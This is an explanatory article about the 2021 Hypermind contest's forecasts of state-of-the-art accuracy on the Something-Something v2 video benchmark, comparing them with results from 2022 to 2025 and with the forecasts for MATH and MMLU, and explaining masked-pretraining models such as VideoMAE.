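# Forecasts of Something-Something v2 video recognition accuracy in the 2021 Hypermind contest

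## What did the contest ask about Something-Something v2?

Something-Something v2 (SSv2) is a dataset of about 220,000 short video clips in which people do ordinary things with objects, such as pushing a cup across a table, folding a cloth, or pretending to open a box. Researchers use it to test whether an AI system can tell which of 174 actions a clip shows. In August 2021 the forecasting platform Hypermind opened a contest in which people predicted, for money, how accurate the best system would be on this test in each of the next four summers. The crowd expected 73.0% for the first summer, and the best reported accuracy was 75.3%. The contest's forecasts were much further off on two tests of mathematics and exam knowledge, which makes the video question a useful comparison.

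### The tournament

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the questions with his research group. Hypermind ran them under the title "Arising Intelligence", as a tournament about progress toward general artificial intelligence. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, lists four benchmarks, that is, standard tests on which researchers compare AI systems:

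- MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems to which the system has to produce its own answer, with no options to choose from.
- MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many school, college and professional subjects.
- Something-Something v2, the video test.
- Adversarial CIFAR-10, which measures how often a system still recognises small photographs after an attacker has slightly altered them to cause mistakes.

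The first three measure what systems can do, and the last measures how well they withstand attacks. Two other questions were about how much computing power different countries and organisations would use for machine-learning experiments.

Forecasters had to predict the state of the art (the highest credibly reported score) on each benchmark as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Hypermind took entries from August until the end of September 2021.

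Each question had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, for a total of $30,000 across the six questions. The organisers put more of the money on later years, with $3,000 across all six questions for 2022 and $12,000 for 2025. Steinhardt estimates that 60 to 70 people took part and that the average payout was about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast. The average for the 2022 SSv2 forecast was probably lower. If the six questions shared each year's money equally, that forecast had a prize pool of $500, or roughly $7 or $8 per person, compared with about $30 per person for 2025. Steinhardt names weak incentives as one possible reason why the forecasts were not better.

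The philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy paid for the forecasts, as Steinhardt later confirmed. A notice on its website, *Hypermind — AI Forecasting*, very likely describes the contract. It lists $147,180 to Hypermind in March 2021 to support forecasts on AI development. The notice does not mention "Arising Intelligence", but the date and purpose fit, and Steinhardt guessed that the money went directly to Hypermind. The sum is almost five times the prize money, so prizes can have been only a small part of what it paid for. Steinhardt also suspected that the funding led to the choice of Hypermind over Good Judgment, a rival forecasting company with a different pool of people.

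Most contests of this kind deal with geopolitics, and Hypermind's regulars, who make money by forecasting, were not as a group specialists in video recognition. Entry seems to have been open to anyone who signed up.

### Forecasts as probabilities, and how to pay for them

Forecasters on Hypermind entered a probability distribution over the possible accuracies, a curve that is higher over the results they thought more likely. The entry form limited how wide the curve could be. Hypermind then combined the individual curves into one for the crowd. The point forecast, such as the 73.0% for June 2022, is the single number that summarises the crowd's curve on Hypermind's dashboard. A curve also gives a 90% credible interval, the range that the forecaster thinks has a 90% chance of containing the result. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen,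 so that about nine in ten of their 90% intervals contain the result.

A careless rule for paying forecasters gives them a reason to misstate what they believe. Zhang and Ding's *Scoring Rules*, a chapter of course notes on forecasting, starts from a seemingly fair rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that the best SSv2 accuracy will pass 73% by the due date. Reporting 60% earns 0.6 points if that happens and 0.4 if it does not, for an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Reporting 100% earns 1 point if it happens and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.60, so the forecaster can expect a higher score by exaggerating.

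A strictly proper scoring rule removes that temptation because forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting exactly what they believe. Zhang and Ding recommend remembering the logarithmic rule as an example. Its score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so scores are negative and closer to zero is better. The two rules compare as follows for the same forecaster, who believes the probability is 60%.

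| Reported chance | Average score, naive rule | Average score, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.52 | −0.67 |
| 90% | 0.58 | −0.98 |
| 100% | 0.60 | minus infinity |

Under the logarithmic rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and false certainty is heavily penalized. For a numerical question like the one on SSv2, the score depends on the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the accuracy that systems actually reach. A narrow curve therefore scores best if it is centered on that accuracy and worst if it is far away. Steinhardt writes that such forecasters are typically paid under a proper scoring rule but does not give Hypermind's formula. The logarithmic rule is one example of a proper scoring rule, and Hypermind may have used a different one.

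The prize pool was fixed, so one participant's winnings reduced what was left for the others, and participants had a reason to keep good arguments private. The question pages contained very little discussion, so for video the contest recorded the forecast as a number and a curve but not much of the reasoning behind them.

### Clips filmed to order

In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) wrote the labels for their video dataset first, then paid people to film clips that matched them. For most large video datasets, people gather clips from the web first and then pay workers to label them.

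The labels are templates with gaps, such as "Putting [something] onto [something]". A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, chose a template from a list, found objects at home, filmed the action and uploaded a clip of two to six seconds. The worker then typed the names of the objects into the gaps, which turned the template into a caption like "Putting a cup onto a table". Because workers picked their own objects, the clips stayed close to things that people really do. In the recognition test, a system has to identify the template but not the objects.

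That first version had 108,499 clips. The second, which the contest used, has 220,847 clips in the same number of action classes, 174. The chipmaker Qualcomm now distributes it. According to Qualcomm's *Something-Something v. 2 Dataset*, five workers checked every clip against its description, and only clips that all five accepted were included. (Qualcomm puts the number of people who filmed the clips at more than 1,300 on that page but more than 5,400 in the download notes.) Some clips still fit more than one label, which limits the accuracy that any system can reach.

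The templates are meant to prevent a system from identifying the action from a single frame. In many older video datasets, a system could do well that way. A network trained on still photographs could name a sport, for example, by recognizing a swimming pool. Goyal and colleagues therefore offered workers groups of similar actions and encouraged them to film the whole group with the same object. One group consists of poking something so lightly that it does not move, poking it so that it moves slightly, and poking it so that it falls over. Other groups pair a real action with a pretended one, such as putting something behind something and only pretending to leave it there. The object is then no clue to the label, and the position of the hand is not much of one either.

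Many classes can be told apart only by the order of events. Qualcomm's download notes list 3,442 clips of "Pushing something from left to right" and 3,195 of "Pushing something from right to left". If the frames of one of these clips were shuffled, nobody could say with confidence which class it belonged to, and if the clip were played backwards, it would look much like the other class. The same holds for covering and uncovering, folding and unfolding, opening and closing, and moving something up or down. A few classes depend on what the object is or can do, such as "Showing a photo of something to the camera" and the several classes in which an object that cannot roll is put onto a slope. But a system that recognised objects perfectly and ignored the order of the frames would fail on a large part of the test.

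The first experiments on the dataset also suggest that the order of frames matters. Goyal and colleagues trained one network that analysed each frame separately and averaged the results, which discards their order, and another that processed short runs of frames together. On a simplified version of the dataset with 40 classes, the averaging network classified 12.0% of videos correctly and the other network 29.7%. The two networks also differed in other ways, so not all of the gap is due to frame order.

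### Splits and scores

Machine-learning researchers divide a dataset so that a system never faces, in the exam, the examples it studied. SSv2 comes in three parts:

| Part | Clips | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 168,913 | The system learns from these clips and their labels |
| Validation set | 24,777 | Researchers check the system on clips it has not learned from |
| Test set | 27,157 | A final check; the labels are withheld |

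In the first version, Goyal and colleagues also kept each worker's clips in a single part, so that a system could not benefit from having seen the same kitchen or pair of hands in training.

Outside researchers do not have the test labels, so they cannot score their own systems on the test set. Published SSv2 scores therefore normally come from the validation set, where anyone can repeat the measurement. Researchers who try many versions of a system on the validation clips and report the best will get a slightly inflated score. One percentage point on the validation set is about 248 clips.

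The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of clips for which the system's top guess matches the label. For a clip in which a finger nudges a mug and the mug shifts by a centimetre, a system might give 45% to "Poking something so lightly that it doesn't or almost doesn't move" and 40% to "Poking something so it slightly moves". If the second label is correct, the clip counts as an error, with no partial credit for ranking the correct label second. Random guessing among the 174 classes would be right about 0.6% of the time.

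Under top-5 accuracy, a clip counts as correct if the right label is among the system's five best guesses, so the nudged mug would be marked correct. In the first results on all 174 classes of the dataset's original version, the same network scored 11.5% by top-1 and about 30% by top-5.

Qualcomm writes that developers' models "can achieve scores of up to 91 percent" on the test set, but does not name the metric. Compared with the forecast of 73.0%, that figure would suggest that the crowd had predicted a score well below what systems could already do. The 91% is probably top-5 accuracy, because it is nearly 16 points above the 75.3% that counted as the record in mid-2022, but Qualcomm does not confirm this. Since the metrics probably differ, the 91% should not go on the same chart as the contest's figures.

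### The rule for settling the question

A forecasting question also needs a resolution rule, which fixes in advance what will count as the answer. Neither of Steinhardt's follow-up posts includes the exact wording for SSv2, but Steinhardt (2023) gives the rule for the two language benchmarks in *AI forecasting two years in*. The answer there is the highest accuracy that anyone has credibly claimed for any machine-learning system by the due date, subject to conditions such as no training on the test set. The video question probably followed the same pattern. That leaves open whether a system could train on other video datasets first, whether the predictions of several systems could be combined, and whether a score from an unreviewed preprint would count.

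Eligibility rules like these can change a result by more than the crowd's error on video. When the 2023 MATH question was resolved, the paper that set the record also described a technique that raised accuracy by about 10%, but the improvement did not count because the technique relied on training data that the rules excluded. Readers of Steinhardt's post also argued over a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code and scored 84.3% on MATH. One reader replied that it was ineligible because the questions assumed that no calculator was available. SSv2 leaves less room for such disputes, since a system either picks the right label out of 174 or does not, but the choice of eligible systems can still matter when the forecast and result differ by only two or three points.

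## How close was the crowd's forecast for June 2022?

When the first questions came due on 30 June 2022, the best accuracy on SSv2 was 2.3 percentage points above the crowd's point forecast, the smallest error on any of the four benchmarks. Steinhardt published the forecasts and results in the table below. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Errors compared with forecast |
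|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | 8.5% fewer |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | 43.1% fewer |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | 24.2% fewer |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | 12.8% more |

Systems did better than the crowd expected on all three tests of capability, and worse on the test of resistance to attack.

### Points and errors

The crowd's forecast of 73.0% was 2.3 percentage points below the actual result of 75.3%, a difference of about 570 of the 24,777 validation clips. In percentage points, the error was more than four times as large on MMLU and about sixteen times as large on MATH, where the record came out on the due date.

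This comparison makes the video forecast look somewhat better than it should. The crowd forecast 73.0%, so it could have underestimated the result by at most 27 points, which is less than its miss on MATH.

Comparing error rates corrects for part of this. The crowd expected the best video system to get 27.0% of clips wrong, and it got 24.7% wrong, which is 8.5% fewer errors than forecast (2.3 / 27.0). On MMLU, the expected error rate was 42.9% and the actual rate was 32.5%, or 24.2% fewer errors. On MATH, the expected rate was 87.3% and the actual rate was 49.7%, or 43.1% fewer. By this measure, the MATH miss is about five times the video miss, compared with sixteen times in percentage points, but the order of the three benchmarks stays the same.

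Some video errors may be unavoidable because the labels are ambiguous. If, for illustration, no system could ever get more than 90% of the clips right, the forecast implied 17.0 points of avoidable errors, and the best system removed 2.3 of them, or 13.5%. That is more than the 8.5% calculated without this limit, but still well below the figure for MMLU, which would rise too with a similar allowance for faulty exam questions.

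The result of 75.3% is open to a small dispute. *VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022) and *OmniMAE* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2022), both from the first half of 2022, report exactly that figure. But *Masked Autoencoders As Spatiotemporal Learners* (Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues, 2022) listed 75.5% in May, before the due date, for a model also trained on another video collection, Kinetics-700. Either the contest's rules excluded this score or whoever settled the question overlooked it. Counting it would change little, raising the miss to 2.5 points and the shortfall in errors to 9.3%.

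### The expected gain

Neither measure accounts for what forecasters already knew. In August 2021 anyone could look up the best score on SSv2, so the hard part was predicting how much it would rise.

The record at that time was probably 69.6%. *Video Swin Transformer* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2021) reported that accuracy in June 2021 and described it as 0.9 points better than the previous best, from a model called MViT. The comparison table that Feichtenhofer and colleagues compiled a year later supports this, since all its higher scores come from models that appeared after the contest closed to entries. An obscure paper from the summer of 2021 may have reported a slightly higher score, but a record far above 70% is unlikely.

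The crowd expected accuracy to rise 3.4 points, from 69.6% to 73.0%. It actually rose 5.7 points, to 75.3%, which was 2.3 points above the forecast and about 1.7 times the expected gain. The same comparison can be made for the two language benchmarks, starting from their 2021 records of 6.9% on MATH and 49.8% on MMLU.

| Benchmark | 2021 record | Expected gain | Actual gain | Actual ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
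| Something-Something v2 | 69.6% (probable) | 3.4 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| MMLU | 49.8% | 7.3 | 17.7 | 2.4 |
| MATH | 6.9% | 5.8 | 43.4 | 7.5 |

The video miss looks much larger here because the divisor is much smaller. The 8.5% figure divides the miss by all the errors the crowd expected to remain, though nobody expected most of them to disappear within a year. Video systems misclassified about 30.4% of clips in August 2021. The crowd expected roughly a ninth of those errors to be eliminated by the following June, but the systems eliminated nearly a fifth.

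The third measure, the ratio of actual to expected gain, is also less stable when the expected gain is small. The ratio is 1.5 if the right baseline is MViT's 68.7% and 1.8 if it is 70.0%. Very cautious forecasts do especially badly. A predicted gain of one point would have given a ratio of almost six, and a prediction of no change would have left the ratio undefined. The ratio of 7.5 on MATH is partly due to how little progress the crowd expected there. The order of the benchmarks is therefore more reliable than the exact ratios.

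A forecast that simply repeated the existing record would have been 5.7 points too low on video. The crowd's forecast was 2.3 points too low, so the crowd anticipated about 60% of the year's progress, compared with 41% on MMLU and 13% on MATH.

The best measure depends on what the forecast is for. The crowd gave a good rough estimate of how well a system would recognise actions in mid-2022, but it considerably underestimated how fast the field was moving, which the contest was meant to find out. The crowd still did better on video than on either language benchmark by all three measures.

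### The credible intervals

The seriousness of a 2.3-point miss depends on how sure the crowd was, so Steinhardt compared the results with the crowd's full probability curves. The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the 90% credible intervals, far out in the upper tails. The results on video and adversarial CIFAR-10 were somewhat in the tails, but the crowd had still given outcomes in that range a meaningful probability.

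Because 75.3% fell inside the crowd's 90% interval, we can work out a rough minimum for the crowd's uncertainty about video. This uses the standard deviation, which measures how widely a curve spreads around its average. If the crowd's curve was a symmetrical bell centred on 73.0%, the top of the interval was 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, with 5% of the probability beyond it. The standard deviation must then have been at least 2.3 / 1.645, or 1.4 points. If it was 2 points, the crowd gave about a one in eight chance to a result of 75.3% or higher.

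Two misses out of four is a poor record for 90% intervals. If the intervals had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, two or more misses would have happened only about 5% of the time. But the questions were not fully independent, because better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU. The misses on those two questions therefore partly reflect a single mistake about language models, which makes them weaker evidence against the crowd's calibration than two independent misses would be.

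The success on video is even weaker evidence. An overconfident crowd whose 90% intervals contained the result only 60% of the time would still pass a single test like this one more often than not.

### The cap on spread

Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be by capping the curve's standard deviation, and the cap varied from question to question. Eli Lifland, who forecast in the contest, complained about the caps when he published his entries in 2021. He wrote that they seemed arbitrary and made both his forecasts and the crowd's much narrower than they should have been, and he advised readers to look mostly at his medians.

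Such a cap can make a forecaster look much more certain than they are. Suppose a forecaster expects 73% on SSv2 and wants a standard deviation of 4 points, which gives a 90% interval from about 66.4% to 79.6%. If the form allows no more than 2 points, the interval shrinks to between 69.7% and 76.3%. The combined curve can be wider than this, but only if forecasters disagree about the centre. If they mostly agree on the centre and are all very unsure, the crowd will look more confident than any of its members actually is.

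The cap also weakens the payment scheme, because a proper scoring rule can reward honest forecasts only if forecasters can enter them. For a bell curve centred on 73.0%, the logarithmic rule would have paid most at a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the distance to the actual result. A cap below 2.3 points would have lowered the score of anyone who wanted exactly that spread. But it could have helped a forecaster who wanted a very wide curve, because the score also falls as the standard deviation rises above 2.3 points. In the example above, the permitted standard deviation of 2 points would have scored slightly better than the 4 points the forecaster wanted.

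How far the cap excuses the crowd differs by benchmark:

- On MMLU it may have decided the verdict. Lifland had written "Why is the max SD so low???" in his notes on that question. He later put the chance that a freer form would have brought the result inside his own 90% interval at 40%, and thought the same might be true of the crowd.
- On MATH it probably made no difference. Lifland had not entered the widest curve allowed. He would have given more weight to high scores if he could have combined several curves, but was 90% sure that 50.3% would still have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, with no limit on the shape of the curve. That forecast was for 2026, and the 2022 result was already at about its 75th percentile.
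- On video, a looser cap would have left the result inside the interval, because widening a curve around the same centre only extends its 90% range.

The crowd's video forecast still counts as a success, but it is weak evidence of how well the forecasters judged their own uncertainty, because the width of their interval may have come from the form as much as from their beliefs.

The form may also have influenced the centre of the curves. In a comment on *AI forecasting two years in*, a participant recalled that the form used in the 2022 round had capped the width of the curves and displayed the current record. The commenter guessed that seeing the record led less informed forecasters to make lower forecasts, closer to it. If the 2021 form also displayed the record, that could help explain why the crowd expected too little progress on all three capability benchmarks, including video, though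 not why it expected too much on adversarial CIFAR-10.

### Eli Lifland's forecasts

Lifland forecast slower progress than the crowd on every question except the one comparing the United States with China, which was not about the speed of progress. He thought Steinhardt deferred too much to the crowd, since anyone could enter the contest. He was particularly sceptical of the crowd's expectation that systems would pass 50% on MATH by 2025, but they did so in the first year.

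The crowd's June 2022 forecast of 73.0% for Something-Something v2 was 2.3 points too low, so a forecast of slower progress would have missed by more. On adversarial CIFAR-10, the crowd's forecast was too high, so lowering it would have been a change in the right direction.

Lifland nevertheless finished slightly above the middle of the field, placing 70th of 146 in that year's contest, according to his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* (Lifland, 2022). That field is about twice Steinhardt's estimate of 60 to 70 people, perhaps because not everyone answered every question. Lifland describes two forecasts, on MATH and MMLU, as bad misses for both himself and the crowd, but he does not include video. The ranking covers the whole contest, so it does not show how he did on the video question alone.

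The retrospective also contains evidence that forms like Hypermind's are only part of the problem. Lifland found that too many results still landed in the extreme tails of his numerical forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting site where users can build a curve from several components. He concluded, "my tails are, on average, not long enough".

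## What happened to accuracy and to the forecasts from 2022 to 2025?

The best accuracy on SSv2 rose 5.7 points between June 2021 and June 2022, but only 2.2 points over the next three years. The crowd had expected steadier progress, so its forecast was too low for 2022 and too high for 2024.

### The record on each 30 June

| Year | Best known top-1 accuracy | Model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
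| 2021 | 69.6% | Video Swin Transformer | |
| 2022 | 75.3% | VideoMAE and OmniMAE | 5.7 |
| 2023 | 77.3% | Masked Video Distillation | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 77.5% | InternVideo2-6B | 0.2 |
| 2025 | 77.5% | InternVideo2-6B | 0 |

In March 2022, Tong and colleagues reported 75.3% for VideoMAE in the first version of their paper, and they reported 75.4% in a later version. The contest's result matches the first figure. In December 2022, Wang, Chen and colleagues reported 77.3% in *Masked Video Distillation*. Both models sort ordinary colour video into all 174 classes. VideoMAE uses 32 frames per clip, and Masked Video Distillation uses 16.

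The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from leaderboards. *Superintelligent AI is possible in the 2020s*, an August 2024 essay by HunterJay, gives 77.5% for InternVideo2-6B, a model with six billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). HunterJay took the score from the leaderboard site Papers with Code. Another leaderboard site, Codesota, lists the 2025 model V-JEPA 2 at 77.3% but marks that score, like all its SSv2 scores, as unverified. Codesota ranks V-JEPA 2 first, but its list has only five models and leaves out InternVideo2.

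The record was probably still 77.5% in 2026. *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* (April 2026) compares models that score at most about 74%.

Another site, Wizwand, lists top-1 scores of 77.5%, 79.8% and 86.1% under separate headings for the same dataset. The first matches InternVideo2-6B's score. Wizwand lists no model or paper for the other two, so they could come from an easier version of the task, with fewer classes or extra inputs such as boxes drawn around the objects. Its headings are also unreliable, since some describe scores as test-set results although outside researchers do not have the test labels. If 86.1% were a genuine score on the standard task, the plateau in the table would be wrong or would have ended.

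### How VideoMAE works

VideoMAE learns in two stages. In the first, masked pretraining, it fills in hidden parts of unlabelled clips. In the second, it learns the 174 labels. On SSv2 the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take 16 frames from a clip, skipping every other frame.
2. Cut them into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep. With frames of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 blocks.
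3. Hide about 90% of the blocks, which leaves roughly 160. The hidden positions are the same in every frame, so each one forms a tube through the whole clip.
4. Give the visible blocks to the main network, a vision transformer, which relates every block to every other.
5. Have a smaller network use the output to predict the pixels of the hidden blocks. Adjust both networks to make the predictions more accurate.
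6. Discard the smaller network and train the main one on labelled clips, with nothing hidden. Researchers call this last step fine-tuning.

The error that training reduces in step 5 is the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) × Σ (x − x̂)²

Here x is the real, normalised value of a pixel in a hidden block, x̂ is the predicted value, and the sum runs over all N hidden values.

Hiding so much of the clip makes the task hard enough to be useful. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a model could fill most small gaps by copying from the frame before or after. The tubes prevent this where little is moving, because they hide the same spot in every frame. To fill it in, the model has to work out what the hand and the object are doing.

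Tong and colleagues tested these choices on a medium-sized network. It classified 69.6% of SSv2 clips correctly after training with 90% of each clip hidden in tubes. Hiding only 75% lowered accuracy to 68.0%, scattering the hidden blocks at random lowered it to 68.3%, and hiding 14 of the 16 frames completely lowered it to 61.5%.

The method also needs little computation for its size. The main network relates every block to every other, so using a tenth of the blocks leaves about a hundredth as many pairs. Pretraining took 19.5 hours on 64 graphics processors. A rival method, which trains a network to recognise altered versions of the same clip, took 61.7 hours and reached only 54.2%.

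### Why masked pretraining raised accuracy

A vision transformer has few built-in assumptions about images or motion, so it needs more data than the 169,000 labelled training clips in SSv2. Before VideoMAE, researchers usually started with a network that had learned about objects, but not movement, from labelled photographs. Tong and colleagues compared several starting points for the same medium-sized network on SSv2 and on Kinetics-400, a set of YouTube clips showing 400 kinds of human activity.

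| Pretraining | SSv2 | Kinetics-400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 68.8% |
| Labelled photographs | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Masked photographs | 64.8% | 78.7% |
| Masked clips from Kinetics-400 | 68.5% | 80.0% |
| Masked clips from SSv2 | 69.6% | 79.6% |

Moving from masked photographs to masked Kinetics clips added 3.7 points on SSv2 but only 1.3 on Kinetics. One likely reason is that motion matters less on Kinetics. Tong and colleagues describe its videos as mostly static and closely tied to their scenes, and they use this to explain why the choice of masking pattern mattered less there than on SSv2.

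Using clips from SSv2 itself added another 1.1 points. Even with only 42,000 of them, accuracy was 68.7%, slightly higher than the 68.5% reached with 240,000 clips from Kinetics. The method therefore made better use of a dataset that researchers already had.

The medium-sized network, with 87 million parameters, only matched the 2021 record, but it used no outside data. Longer pretraining raised its score to 70.8%. A larger network, with 305 million parameters, reached 74.3%, and doubling the number of frames raised that to 75.4%. Most of the improvement over the old record came from the larger network, which masked pretraining made it possible to train well on a fairly small dataset.

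*Masked Feature Prediction for Self-Supervised Visual Pre-Training* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar jump before VideoMAE, reaching 75.0% in December 2021. Its model, MaskFeat, predicts a summary of the edges in each hidden region rather than the pixels themselves. So 5.4 points of the year's 5.7-point gain came within three months of the contest closing to entries, and the crowd's forecast for June 2022 was out of date by the end of 2021.

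### What later models added

Pixels are a noisy training target because much of what a model learns to predict can be incidental detail, such as the exact shade of a tablecloth. In Masked Video Distillation, Wang and colleagues instead used two already trained models as teachers, one pretrained on masked photographs and the other on masked video. A new student model receives a clip with most of its blocks hidden and learns to predict how each teacher would represent the missing parts. It is then trained on the labels in the usual way.

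Among medium-sized networks, students of the video teacher scored 71.8% on SSv2 and students of the image teacher scored 71.4%, but students of the image teacher did better on Kinetics. Students of both teachers scored 72.5% on SSv2. A large student scored 76.7%, 2.4 points higher than VideoMAE at the same size. The largest student, with about twice as many parameters, set the record of 77.3%.

V-JEPA 2 made progress that is not reflected in the record, because it reached high accuracy without fine-tuning the whole network. *Exploring Multi-Order Self-Similarity for Motion Understanding* lists it among models with a frozen backbone, meaning that the pretrained network stays fixed and only a small added part learns from the labels. High accuracy is harder to reach this way. The version in that comparison scored 74.0%, close to VideoMAE's result, and the larger version on Codesota came within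 0.2 points of the record.

### Why the curve flattened

After one large gain from masked pretraining, making models bigger raised accuracy less and less. Within Masked Video Distillation, going from 87 million to 305 million parameters raised accuracy by about 3.0 points, or 1.7 points per doubling. Roughly doubling the size to 633 million added 0.6 points. InternVideo2-6B is more than nine times as large as the 633-million-parameter model and scored 0.2 points higher, a difference of about 50 validation clips. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The gap is also too small to show which model is better, because the sampling error of a single score is nearly 0.3 points.

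More unlabelled video did not help much either. The original V-JEPA learned from about two million videos and scored 74.3% with a frozen backbone. V-JEPA 2, at the same network size, learned from a collection about eleven times larger and scored 74.0%.

HunterJay suggests that researchers shifted their effort in 2022 from image and video classification, which had been at the centre of AI research in 2021, to language models. The best SSv2 model in 2024 was much smaller than the largest language models. However, InternVideo2-6B brought only a small gain, so it is doubtful that more parameters alone would have helped. A more plausible cause is that fewer people were looking for new methods, which had produced most of the earlier gains.

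Researchers' use of the dataset has also changed. Several papers from 2026 use SSv2 to test low-compute additions to existing networks and do not attempt the overall record. *PKS^4* (2026) inserts a single motion-tracking module into a network pretrained on images and captions. *Frame2Freq* (2026) trains small add-ons and improves on its main baseline by 0.9 points. These results are useful to people with limited computing power, but they would not resolve a question about the highest score in the world.

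Newer video tests also suit general-purpose models better. *VideoNet*, a 2026 benchmark, covers 1,087 actions in 38 fields, including knot-tying, figure skating and surgical stitching. The model watches a clip and answers yes or no to whether it shows a named action, so researchers can test a chatbot without first training it on the dataset. After seeing three examples of the action, GPT-5 answered 72.5% of the questions correctly and the older GPT-4.1 answered 72.7%. Both models date from 2025. Their scores cannot be compared with accuracy on Something-Something v2, where a model chooses among 174 labels.

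HunterJay thought general models of this kind might do very well on SSv2 if somebody ran them on it, and predicted that they would then beat the crowd's 2025 forecast. If that is right, the record stayed flat partly because of which systems researchers chose to test.

### Ambiguous labels and the accuracy ceiling

Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to remove. Pretending to throw a ball involves almost the same movement as throwing it, and the difference may be visible in only a few frames at the edge of the picture. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) includes a group of classes like these, such as pouring something and pretending to pour it, or turning something upside down and pretending to do so.

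The best version of VideoMAE ranked the correct label first for 75.4% of clips and among its top five for 95.2%. So in about 80% of its errors (19.8 of 24.6 points), the correct label was in second to fifth place. We would expect this if many clips fit two labels, but also if the labels were clear and the model missed small differences, so we cannot locate the ceiling from the top-5 score alone.

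The dataset's quality check does not settle this either, because a clip that matches its own description can also fit a neighbouring label. A better test would be to show people the clips without labels and have them choose among all 174 labels. How often they chose the official label would give a rough ceiling for model accuracy, although a model can exceed it by learning the habits of the people who filmed the clips. Steinhardt's chart of the forecasts puts expert performance at 90%, which he describes as an approximation.

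VideoNet's pilot study had a similar problem. People who had only the names of the actions often misidentified them, and many clips were mislabelled. Written definitions helped considerably. VideoNet's error rate would probably be higher than SSv2's because its actions are more specialised than any in SSv2, but SSv2's workers also had little more than a short phrase to work from.

What the forecasters got wrong depends on the ceiling, the highest accuracy a model could reach on this dataset. If it is near 80%, models had almost reached it by 2023, and forecasters who predicted more than 80% misjudged the dataset. If it is near 90%, models could still improve on more than half of the 22.5% of clips that InternVideo2-6B got wrong, and the forecasters misjudged the pace of research.

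### The crowd's forecasts for 2023, 2024 and 2025

Steinhardt's 2022 post plots the crowd's later forecasts for video but gives only the 2022 number in the text. His 2023 review covers only MATH and MMLU. HunterJay scored the video forecast for June 2024, which he gives as 83%. He probably read it off a chart, since his figure for MATH is 32% and Steinhardt's is 31%. The video number could therefore be off by about a percentage point.

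The best score in June 2024 was 77.5%, about 5.5 points below the crowd's forecast of 83%. The best system got 22.5% of clips wrong, about a third more than the 17% forecast. Accuracy rose 7.9 points from the 2021 record of 69.6%, while the crowd had expected a rise of 13.4 points. The forecast was still closer to the result than the 2021 record was.

By the same calculation as for 2022, the 90% credible interval of the crowd's curve for 2024 would have reached down to 77.5% only if the curve's standard deviation was at least 3.3 points. That much uncertainty is reasonable for a forecast almost three years ahead, but Hypermind's cap may not have allowed it.

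The values for 2023 and 2025 in the table below lie on a straight line through the two known forecasts. They are illustrative and don't represent the crowd's view.

| Year | Crowd's forecast | Straight line | Best known score | Score minus line, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 73.0% | 73% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| 2023 | plotted only | 78% | 77.3% | −0.7 |
| 2024 | about 83% | 83% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
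| 2025 | plotted only | 88% | 77.5% | −10.5 |

The crowd may have expected the rate of progress on video to change over time. It expected progress on MATH to speed up, with forecasts of 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. On video, it may have expected progress to slow as scores approached 90%. If accuracy kept rising by about 4 points a year, the pace the crowd expected for the first year, it would reach 77% in 2023 and 85% in 2025.

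Even without assuming a line, the crowd's 2025 forecast was probably at least 83%, and so too high by 5.5 points or more. A record can only stay the same or rise, so a consistent crowd could not have forecast less for 2025 than for 2024. The same reasoning puts the 2023 forecast between 73% and 83%, so it could have been too low, too high or almost right.

The later results also support Eli Lifland's expectation of slower progress. For June 2024, any forecast between 72% and 83% would have been closer to the result than the crowd's forecast.

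## Why was video closer to expectations than MATH and MMLU?

The most likely reason is that the video record rose by a few points, as records on established benchmarks usually do, while new general-purpose language models raised the MATH and MMLU records in large jumps. This is an inference, because Steinhardt's reviews do not explain why the crowd did better on video. He suggested that the forecasters may have lacked skill, and he noted the odd timing of the MATH result. A reader of his first review argued that MATH was too new to forecast with confidence. The arguments below about room to improve and types of model are also inferences, drawn from the scores.

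### Room to improve

The high starting point on video left less room for a large miss. Log-odds allow a fairer comparison because they have no upper or lower limit. For an accuracy p, they are:

ln(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of an accuracy is the natural logarithm of the number of right answers per wrong one. On video, the crowd expected 2.70 right answers per wrong one (0.730 / 0.270), and the best model got 3.05 (0.753 / 0.247). The miss is the difference between their logarithms, 1.11 − 0.99 = 0.12. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as a rise from 73% to 88%.

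| Benchmark | Expected rise in log-odds | Actual rise | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| MMLU | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| MATH | 0.67 | 2.61 | 1.94 |

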